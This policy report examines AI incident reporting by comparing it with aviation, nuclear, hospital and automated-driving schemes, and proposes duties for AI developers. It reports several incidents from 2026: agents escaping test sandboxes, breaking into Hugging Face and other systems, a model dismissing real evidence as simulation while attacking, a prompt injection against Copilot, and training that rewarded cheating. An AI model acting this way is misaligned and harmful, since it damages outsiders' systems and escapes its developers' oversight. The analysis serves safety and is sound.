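Investigators can also use the three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish to decide what to ask for. "System" causes are flaws in how the developer built the agent, and "contextual" causes are problems with its task, tools or information. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's own failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

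An investigator needs evidence to determine what caused an agent's failure. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, including its reasoning. System documentation shows how the developer trained the model and what changed between versions. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what permissions the agent had and what errors occurred. The investigator may also need to run the same version of the system again.

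The researchers tried their method on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. They could list possible causes from public information but could not tell which was correct. Copilot might have mistaken the instructions for its user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first cause would call for better ways of marking who gave each instruction, while the second would call for different training.

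The same ambiguity appears in the case of Mythos 5's malicious software package. The table applies the framework to it.

| Kind of cause | What happened | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | The model was told it had no internet access but had it, and nothing said which systems were off limits | Prompts, network settings, and approvals at Anthropic and Irregular |
| System | Training may have encouraged the model to explain away inconvenient evidence | Training records and comparisons with other models |
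| Cognitive (understanding) | The model concluded that the real internet was a simulation | Its logged reasoning, and other copies' reading of the same evidence |
| Cognitive (decision) | The model kept attacking even when it accepted that the harm might be real | Reruns with altered evidence |

The two cognitive errors are hard to tell apart from the log alone. Before revising its July account, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In reruns of the incident, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause in training.

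Anyone can now read the Mythos 5 transcript, but repeating those experiments requires access to the model. METR had no such access to the main model at OpenAI, so it could be more certain of what those agents wrote about their motives than of what would have changed their behaviour.

Investigators also need the records to still exist. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer where it had detected misuse. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months after it happened. Nobody could have found the break-in if the company had deleted its test records after 30 days.

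The framework covers the agent and its surroundings but omits the company. An aviation scheme that the researchers cite as a model also classifies poor supervision and organisational pressures. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the test continue, a decision that fits none of the framework's three kinds of cause. To explain it, an investigator would need internal messages and interviews with the people involved, some of whom might prefer not to talk.

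### Invitation or legal right

Arnold and Llerena, who had earlier checked the break-in against California's law, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. According to Common Dreams, they say that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's consent have examined the break-in. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The board can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. The companies involved contribute technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

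The strongest reason for a legal right is that some companies will refuse to answer. After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). News emerged in September that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won a House majority in the November elections. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, which are harder to refuse than a letter.

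Some officials can already demand answers, but their main job is not to help other developers learn from failures. State attorneys general issue subpoenas to find out whether a company broke the law, so its staff have reason to say as little as possible. The EU's AI Office can require information about a developer's models, but it doesn't have to publish what it learns. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when.

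Inquiries that a company invites are quicker than those that rely on subpoenas, and they probably get more help from staff. METR's team was at work eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published four weeks later. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to the team in some depth, and OpenAI raised the limits on how fast the team could process data. An investigator with a subpoena can get a company's transcripts but may not find an engineer willing to explain what they leave out. A public body would also need a large computing budget and people who can interpret such records. METR used $400,000 of computing, mostly to examine a single week of agent activity.

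However, outside investigators need a company's goodwill to be invited, and they can lose it. METR acknowledges that an investigator who needs to be invited again has a reason to be gentle. Employees may also speak less freely after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

Arnold and Llerena would let the federal body work with outside experts such as METR. This could preserve much of the speed of investigations by invitation, because a developer could still bring in investigators of its choice within days. The developer would know that the public body could later take up any question the invited investigators had been told to leave out. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR could have studied the agents' behaviour as it did, while the public body asked who decided to let the tests continue on 27 June and who approved their restart on 7 July.

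## Has incident reporting prevented repeated failures in other industries?

Incident reporting has probably prevented some repeated failures in aviation and nuclear power, but nobody has managed to measure how many. It has achieved much less in hospitals, which file huge numbers of reports but make few changes in response. Reporting worked best where somebody investigated the reports and somebody could make companies act on them. Even under those conditions, it could fail badly. In 2002, workers at a nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in its reactor's lid, caused by a kind of corrosion that the industry had been reporting for more than 30 years.

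AI researchers often cite these industries as models. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) presented the AI Incident Database as AI's version of aviation's records, arguing that without a collective memory "companies repeatedly make the same mistakes". In a 2023 expert survey quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, 96% of the 51 people who answered agreed that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. There is less evidence that such reporting works than this agreement suggests.

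### Two flights into Dulles

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, received clearance for their landing approach. The captain thought this allowed him to descend straight to 1,800 feet, and he did so about 25 nautical miles out, where the chart set a minimum of 3,400 feet. The aircraft landed safely, and the crew reported the mistake through a new company programme that kept reporters anonymous and promised not to punish them. United contacted the Dulles control tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart. The pilots all read it correctly, so United recommended no changes and sent its own crews a reminder.

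Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no accepted way to warn the rest of the industry, according to CALLBACK's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as calling it "most unfortunate" that the first incident had not led to an open report and a broad warning.

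A channel between the airlines might have prevented the 1974 TWA crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also missed chances to act. The US Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and TWA told the FAA in July 1970 that confusion over approach clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a notice about the problem that December but cancelled it the following June.

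Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In 1975 the FAA announced a national confidential reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots would be more willing to report mistakes to an agency that could not fine them. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to enforce its rules. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

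By 1996 NASA's aviation reporting system had processed more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports. The alerts covered hazards such as an ambiguous taxiway sign in Louisiana and a faulty part in a Boeing 747's autopilot. The system has now received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries.

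Airlines must report accidents through a separate process, and the NTSB investigates the causes. Neither NASA nor the NTSB could easily do the other's job, because NASA receives reports of many small problems but mostly relies on the reporters' accounts, while the NTSB studies a few disasters in depth.

### Did the reports make flying safer?

CALLBACK, NASA's own bulletin about the system, says the system has certainly saved lives. That is probably true, but fatal accidents would have become rarer without the system. The president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls equipment that warns pilots of rising ground a key contributor to the "dramatic decline" in such accidents. This equipment protects a crew that has misread a confusingly worded clearance, even if nobody has reported the wording. Engines, radar and training also improved over the same decades.

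Researchers also cannot compare airlines that had the system with similar ones that did not, because it opened to every US airline at once. They can't judge its effect from the number of reports either, because pilots choose whether to file them.

Following one hazard at a time would be more convincing. After NASA warned about the airport sign in Louisiana, someone could have checked whether the airport replaced it and whether pilots still took the wrong turn. This would show whether one warning led to a fix and whether the fix worked, though not how reporting affected the national accident rate.

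American railways tried to copy the aviation system. Although NASA also ran the railway version and promised the same confidentiality, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the difference partly to the FAA's efforts to involve the aviation industry early in the design.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

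Nuclear power provides the clearest case of a lesson from one plant not reaching others. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting out the water that cooled the reactor. One gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and that the leak lasted only about 20 minutes.

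The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began almost exactly the same way 18 months later, according to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014). Mike Derivan had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier incident. At Three Mile Island, the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators reduced emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the reactor's core melted.

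Several people had warned of the danger before the accident. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants, and one of its engineers wrote more than a year earlier that the same event at full power would quite possibly damage the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, raised a similar danger in January 1978. An engineer at another electricity company sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis that April and waited nine months for an answer. Valves of this kind had already stuck open at least nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors; the American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts the number at eleven. Neither the supplier nor the regulator passed the warnings on to the plants.

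Detection and investigation had both worked well enough, but the lesson was lost at escalation and delivery. Even if someone had sent it to Three Mile Island, it might have been lost there too, because analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Those reports sometimes took months to reach the right people, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. Birch, the hypothetical developer that ignores Alder's report on their shared gateway, similarly fails to learn from another organization's experience.

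### An institute with the power to insist

After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons from such events. By 2007 they were sending it more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per plant, usually within 50 days of an event, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO analysed the reports for problems that other plants might share and sent out warnings at several levels of urgency.

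Members had to act on the recommendations in INPO's highest level of warning, and INPO's teams visited each plant to check that they had. If a company refused, INPO's chief executive could call the company's chief executive. INPO could then approach the company's board and finally suspend its membership, which would have made insurance harder to get. INPO had never suspended anyone. It reported that on one of these visits, a team checking an earlier recommendation found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically. This is about as close as the industry comes to direct evidence that a report from one plant prevented a failure at another, although the example comes from INPO itself.

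The nuclear industry's record improved. INPO reports that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that most had none by 2007. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average number of significant events per year had been almost zero for more than 25 years. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after Three Mile Island.

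It is much harder to say how much of this came from INPO's reports. David and his co-authors studied reforms led by the regulator, which had also stationed inspectors at every plant and required immediate notice of serious events. Plants also bought control-room simulators and rewrote their emergency instructions. All of this happened at the same plants in the same years, and some of these changes probably drew on lessons from the reports, so the effects are not separate even in principle.

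The improvement may also not extend to the worst accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that incidents and accidents at civil nuclear sites had become rarer since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, but that the risk of extreme losses remained. By 2015, the rate was 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year for every 400 plants. Most of the reports a reporting system collects are about frequent events. For AI developers, a fall in the number of small escapes would not necessarily mean that a rare catastrophe had become less likely.

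### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheard in the 1970s, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still contained it.

This time INPO had existed for 23 years, and the industry had plenty of information. Engineers had first seen cracks in such nozzles at a French reactor in 1991. In 1993 the American industry and its regulator, the NRC, considered whether leaks could badly corrode a lid, and decided that plant staff would notice in time. Davis-Besse itself had already had at least two cases of corrosion that turned out worse than expected. An NRC task force (NRC, 2002) concluded that the damage was preventable, and that the plant, the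 industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up what they knew.

Sharing a report from another plant probably did eventually prevent an accident at Davis-Besse, but only after the regulator threatened to force the owner to inspect. In 2001 the other plant found dangerous cracks of the same type, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's spring refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on a date in February. The inspection led to the discovery of the cavity.

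By June 2026, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and found an explanation that let the work continue, as the NRC and the nuclear industry had in 1993. Better access to other companies' reports does not solve this problem, because people can explain those away too.

### Hospitals and their millions of reports

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation but investigated much less. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year, enough to occupy an analyst reading 100 every working day for roughly 80 years.

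Hospital incident reports still missed most of the harm to patients. In 2007 researchers compared the incident reports at one large English hospital with the notes of about 1,000 patients, and found that staff had reported only about 5% of the incidents that hurt someone. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured about 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Those hospitals made few changes to their policies or practices because of the reports they did get.

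A 2015 review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, cited by Wei and Heim, covered 43 studies of hospital reporting systems. It found some evidence that reports led to local changes, such as a new procedure on a ward, but little evidence that patients did better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It contrasted this with transport, where investigation boards look for root causes and their findings lead to safety measures.

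Fear of lawsuits is part of why doctors don't report. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. But more reports might not have helped hospitals that were already struggling to use the ones they had. AI developers have an advantage because a model can do the reading, as Claude did when Anthropic searched for past break-ins. Reading was only one of the hospitals' bottlenecks, though, and someone at Birch would still have to decide to delay the next launch while engineers repair the gateway.

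### What Cruise left out

Automated driving is the closest of these industries to AI agent development, since its developers also compete to release software whose mistakes they cannot fully predict. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. They initially had to report the most serious ones within a day. Because the order applied to all of them, no company could legally withhold these reports to look safer than its rivals.

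On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging.

Cruise omitted the part of the incident that other developers most needed to know about. They could test whether their own cars would move off with a person underneath, but they could learn little from a collision caused by another driver. A report can be on time and have every field filled in but still leave out the most useful information.

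California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal safety agency $1.5 million, and that November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits did it far more harm. California's AI incident law also has small fines, but it involves no permit that the state could suspend.

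Rivals may not learn much from even accurate crash reports. The agency publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions of what happened as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so. Nobody seems to have shown that the order stopped one developer from repeating another's crash.

Data breaches provide better evidence that compulsory reporting works, because researchers can compare American states with different rules. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. The most likely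 reason is that companies protected data better when they knew they would have to report breaches. This deterrence is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that companies learned from one another's reports.

### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of a new reporting scheme because it depends on how much people use the technology, how often it fails, and what share of the failures somebody notices and reports. The figures below are invented.

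| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 50 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Share found and reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 90 |

The number of reports rises by 350%, although each run is now half as likely to go wrong. Total harm has still risen by half because people are running more agents, so outsiders whose systems the agents enter are no safer overall. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the difficulty of telling more harmful systems from more widely used ones as one of four problems with raw incident counts, and proposes estimating use and harm separately.

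Conversely, if Alder's lawyers persuade its engineers to stop writing things down, Alder will file fewer reports and seem to have become safer.

Crash reports for automated driving have the same problem. The federal safety agency warns that its crash data are not adjusted for distance driven, and that companies whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than those that rely on customers to call. A ranking of carmakers by reported crashes would therefore partly reflect which companies receive data automatically.

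The share of reports that involve harm is more informative. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. These ratios may not apply to AI, but a developer that reports ten break-ins and no near misses is probably not looking for near misses.

Aviation can also rely on its count of crashes, because an airliner cannot crash unnoticed. Claude's January break-in went undetected for about seven months, so AI developers cannot rely on a count of known incidents. A better method, like that of the English researchers who read patients' notes, could be to search a random sample of each developer's test records every year, using the same procedure, and calculate the number of incidents per million runs. The result would not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

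### How far AI resembles these industries

AI has few frontier developers, which should make incident reporting easier. Their number is closer to INPO's 27 members in 2007 than to the 800 railways. INPO also let 18 suppliers take part, and a similar arrangement for AI could include testing companies such as Irregular. But having few developers helps mainly with failures inside those companies and their suppliers, because once a model is on sale, any business that uses it may see it fail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries at once.

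Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. INPO's members believed that an accident at any plant would hurt them all, and for most of its early history they did not compete for the same customers. Encouragingly, they kept sharing after deregulation made some of them rivals. Airlines compete fiercely but seldom advertise that their rivals are less safe. An AI developer may gain customers when an agent's escape embarrasses a rival, at least until the public or Congress turns against the whole industry. Wei and Heim add that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need to learn from a failure.

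AI models also change much faster than reactors do. Dozens of plants may use the same make of valve for decades, so a report about it stays useful for years. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a prototype that nobody outside the company will ever use. Lessons about how that model behaves will soon be out of date, but those about open connections and unmonitored tests should last. Reporting must also be faster. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet around 26 May 2026. A report sent 50 days later, which is respectable by INPO's standards, would have arrived on 15 July, four days after the agents entered Hugging Face.

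People also agree less about why AI systems fail. Once investigators knew that the Dulles crews had misunderstood a phrase, the FAA could change it. But OpenAI and METR studied the same break-in and still described the agents' motive differently. Developers can close an open connection without settling such questions, but they may not know which change to training would stop a model from looking for another.

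Aviation's reporting system also depends on individuals. Pilots can write to NASA without asking their airline, and they have reasons to do so, since they have licences to protect and fly the planes that an uncorrected hazard would endanger. American AI laws and SAFE, a proposed scheme that borrows from aviation and cybersecurity, rely mainly on reports from companies, whose lawyers read them first. Some of aviation's other programmes rely on unions, which hardly exist in AI. The OpenAI employees who saw the message board in May had no equivalent of NASA to report to.

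Incident reporting in aviation and medicine concentrates on products already in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends "adverse event" reporting for AI chiefly to monitor what models do after release. But nearly all the serious AI break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a scheme that copied aviation and medicine too closely would have missed them.

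AI has one great advantage over all of these industries because investigators can replay a failure. An airline cannot repeat a flight with the same crew and weather but one word of the clearance changed. Anthropic has already done something like this with its own incidents and with a rival's. Other developers could use any report they receive to test their own models in the same way, before anyone agrees on the cause. However, the report has to describe the original test in enough detail, which depends on what the company recorded. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

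## What would a reporting scheme need so that other developers act on it?

A reporting scheme would need to require other developers to check their own systems for a reported failure and respond by a set date. Proposals for AI incident reporting focus on the company that had the incident and mostly leave other developers free to ignore what they learn. A scheme would also need to cover near misses involving unreleased models, because the earliest useful warnings of 2026 came from such near misses.

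### What should trigger a report?

The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions that every company would apply in the same way, tied to stated thresholds or kinds of harm and written with help from the companies that will have to report. It argues that if the wording is vague, each developer will read it differently and nobody will be able to compare the results. A trigger based on harm is also simpler to apply, because engineers can usually establish whether an agent injured somebody more easily than whether it behaved "concerningly".

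Arnold and Llerena would make the trigger much wider. They want companies to report events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still require a report, but a company could no longer decline to report just because it had found neither. They accept that wide triggers are tolerable only if the reports are short, and would keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let an agency adjust the list, so companies could stop reporting a type of event once everybody understood it.

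Arnold and Llerena are right that the scheme should include near misses, but "unexpected" is a poor test because a company that has seen a hundred escapes could call the next one expected. A trigger can cover near misses and still be as precise as the Forum would like. For example, a developer might have to report whenever an agent makes a network connection that the written test plan did not allow, or acts on an outsider's system without permission. An engineer could usually decide this from the logs, without judging whether deception or catastrophe was involved. The first rule would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, the Irregular cases and the escape of Kimi K3. The second would have covered the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately allowed internet access.

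One argument for reporting everything, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, is that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. A single agent's note on a server looks minor, for example, but OpenAI's message board was made up of many such notes. A company can, however, supply this evidence as a monthly count without filing a separate report on every note.

### A short notice first

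Early reports are often wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a tight deadline produces unreliable reports if the form assumes the company already knows the root cause. Arnold and Llerena would solve this by letting a company send a simple notice first and a thorough account after it has dealt with the incident.

American cybersecurity rules already work this way. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes rules that give federal agencies one hour to notify the government's cybersecurity agency of an incident and leave root-cause analysis until the end. Banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator. The European Commission's form for AI incidents is also staged, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive cause left for a final report.

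Sidhu and colleagues point out that open questions like these can produce uninformative answers. Another developer needs only a few facts from the first notice: what the agent did, what kind of test it was in, whose software or testing service was involved, and what to look for. The form should also include the date of the event and whether that date is known, estimated or unknown, an approach Sidhu and colleagues mention. If Meta had given even an estimated date, nobody would have had to work out from Irregular's statements whether Meta had ignored a warning.

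Arnold and Llerena would allow a relaxed reporting timetable for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, so that the company can concentrate on repairs. That suits a government that wants to learn about AI in general, but not a developer that is about to run a similar test. The UK institute began its test four days after OpenAI's public announcement, so even a week's delay would have been too long.

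The full report can take weeks and should be much more detailed. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent should record. Their list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and wrote, and the identity and permissions it used. They also want the report to compare the tools the agent could have used with those it did use, and the independence its designers intended with what it had in practice. They focus mainly on attacks on agents, but think the same description could serve for cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Such comparisons would have been useful in the Irregular tests, where agents were meant to have no internet access but had unrestricted access.

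### Who reports, and who hears about it?

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that people are more candid when they aren't afraid. The Frontier Model Forum worries that sharing could trigger a duty to report. A simple remedy is for the law to count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an event, whether or not it has told anyone. Sharing the event would then create no new duty.

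The best argument for mandatory reporting is that companies with something to hide don't volunteer it. Dixon and Frase therefore propose requiring reports of defined incidents, accepting voluntary reports of everything else, and giving citizens, journalists and watchdogs a public channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. Part of their evidence is that the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in less than two years after it made reporting compulsory in 2021. Much of that increase probably did come from the requirement, though the comparison exaggerates the effect because investigating a crash takes far more work than recording one and more cars had the technology by then.

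All three channels would have been of some use in 2026. OpenAI volunteered its six September cases. The teacher whose chemistry wiki the agents edited would have had somewhere to report the edits, and Meta would have had to give a fuller account than a press statement.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers the most developed proposal for who should receive the reports. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive reports of incidents and near misses. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models, so a rival would learn what a model did but not its design, training data or computing power. Where necessary, the company's name would be removed from reports sent to other developers. Only developers that contribute reports would receive any. To discourage companies from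 dropping out, each could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for as long as it took part in good faith.

Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between safety information and training secrets is hard to draw, and agents make it harder. The part of the explanation that a rival most needs is that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which is also a training secret.

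Limiting access to developers who contribute reports of their own is sensible for detailed reports, which take a lot of work to write, but a bad idea for urgent warnings. If a developer outside the scheme never hears that its test network may be open, the harm falls on the people whose systems its agents enter. Short warnings should therefore go to everyone who runs such tests, whether or not they contribute.

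Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies under-report when they fear exposing their intellectual property. They cite the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no system for verifying that states comply. Arnold and Llerena reply that public discussion of the Hugging Face break-in let outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, ask many of the best questions about it. A scheme can combine some confidentiality with some public discussion by keeping the first notice confidential for a few weeks and then publishing the lesson.

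### Protection without immunity

Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from legal liability for taking part, as some environmental and financial rules already do. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory but does not punish reporters and removes their identities. This shows that a duty to report and protection for reporters can coexist.

The law can protect an incident report without protecting the conduct it describes. If reporting an incident made it impossible to sue, a careless developer could escape the consequences by reporting promptly, and the blameless victims of an escaped agent could not seek compensation in court. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and use its own logs as evidence, but it could not use OpenAI's incident report. The protection could lapse if a report was late or knowingly false, consistent with the penalties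 Kolt and colleagues propose for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

### Unreleased models and the companies that test them

Developers usually use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would therefore shift the focus of reporting from released models to internal ones. The United States currently has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's rules may not cover OpenAI's prototype either.

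The duty to report should cover only agents that get out of their sandboxes. Once a prototype reaches the internet, other people have an interest in knowing, whether or not the model has a release date. This limit answers developers who object that prototypes misbehave all the time, that testing is meant to find this out, and that reports would reveal unannounced models.

Test suppliers need duties of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's break-ins as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Irregular, the supplier, was the only company that could see the whole pattern. But when a reporter asked on 7 August whether the fault had affected customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, it would not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).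 Irregular may have owed its other customers confidentiality, which is a good reason to set the duty in law. The law could require a tester that finds a fault in a shared environment to notify, within two days, every customer that has used the environment.

Public testers can be slow too. The UK institute detected its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned of its model's part in it only on 3 August. OpenAI then promised to work out clearer rules on when its testing partners must notify it. Those rules will help OpenAI, but they won't get a warning to anyone else. Kolt and colleagues list developers, governments and independent experts as recipients, which leaves no obvious place for a commercial tester.

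### A duty to check and answer

A well-designed report won't prevent repeat failures unless the people who receive it act on it. The table shows what a developer should do under several schemes when it hears about another developer's failure. The last row covers INPO, the American nuclear industry's institute, for comparison.

| Scheme or proposal | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing, since the laws do not send reports to other developers |
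| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Nothing, though it may use the information to check its own systems |
| Arnold and Llerena | Nothing, though the government could warn vulnerable companies |
| Dixon and Frase | Nothing binding, though an investigation agency would make recommendations |
| Kolt and colleagues | Test its models for the reported risk and update its safeguards, with no duty to do so and no deadline |
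| INPO | Act on the most serious class of warning, and let inspectors check |

None of the AI schemes in the table requires developers to check and answer reports. Kolt and colleagues come closest, since they expect developers to test their current models for risks that others have discovered. But a developer could still ignore a report without breaking any rule and without anyone knowing.

Some other fields require organizations to act on known faults. When the US aviation regulator finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can order every operator to inspect or repair it by a fixed date, after which an aircraft that hasn't complied can't legally fly. A 2021 directive requires US federal civilian agencies to meet government deadlines for fixing certain software flaws that attackers are known to be using. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which people often propose as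 a model for AI, can't require anyone to carry out its recommendations, as Dixon and Frase note.

To see how the duty might work for AI developers, suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, reports that its ticket-buying agent got out through a faulty gateway.

1. A central body decides within a day whether the warning is serious enough to need answers. It writes the question itself, because Alder may have misunderstood its own incident. It might ask "Has any of your agents reached the internet from a test that was meant to be sealed?"
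2. At Birch, a named person acknowledges the question the next working day.
3. Within a week, Birch tries to reach the internet from each of its running tests, and has its suppliers do the same.
4. Within 30 days, Birch searches its past records and answers yes, no or cannot tell. It states how many records it searched, how it searched them and what it has changed.
5. The central body combines the answers and sends them round.

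The deadlines are only suggestions, and the last step would be valuable even if they changed. If three developers answer yes and name the same supplier, the central body can see a shared fault that none of them could have seen alone.

A developer could search its records carelessly and answer no, so its answer should include the number of records searched and the method, and the central body should repeat a few of the searches. A developer that searches in good faith can also miss an incident, as Anthropic did when its first review missed the company's oldest break-in. Developers should therefore be free to correct their answers later without a penalty.

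A stronger objection, from the Frontier Model Forum, is that requiring people to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them. The same is true of requiring people to check. A company with two overworked security engineers won't search well just because a regulator has set a deadline. This is a weak excuse for frontier developers, since the American laws define the large ones as those with revenue above $500 million. The objection is fair for small testing firms, which might need longer deadlines or help from their customers.

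Developers can act before a law requires it. Anthropic already requires outside testers to meet conditions before running its unreleased models without safeguards, and it could add a requirement to respond to warnings.

### What notices in May and June could have done

OpenAI had at least three occasions to send a notice before its agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. The table gives the deadline for each notice under three possible rules, counting from the day somebody at OpenAI saw the problem.

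| What staff saw | 72 hours | Four business days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 1 June | 10 June |
| Alert about agents moving through the network, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Administrator-level compromise of a server, 5 July | 8 July | 9 July | 20 July |

Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report the June alert, by which time its agents had been inside Hugging Face for a day. But which event triggers a report matters more than the deadline. A 15-day rule that covered the May sighting would have required a report 20 days earlier than a 72-hour rule that first applied to the June alert.

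The following example applies the four-business-day rule under generous assumptions to show what a notice might have changed. It assumes that the rule covers near misses in the training and testing of unreleased models, that the clock starts when any employee sees the event, and that the employee knows it is reportable. It also assumes that a central body forwards the notice the same day to all frontier developers and to the organisations that test their models, including Irregular and the UK institute. None of these conditions existed in 2026.

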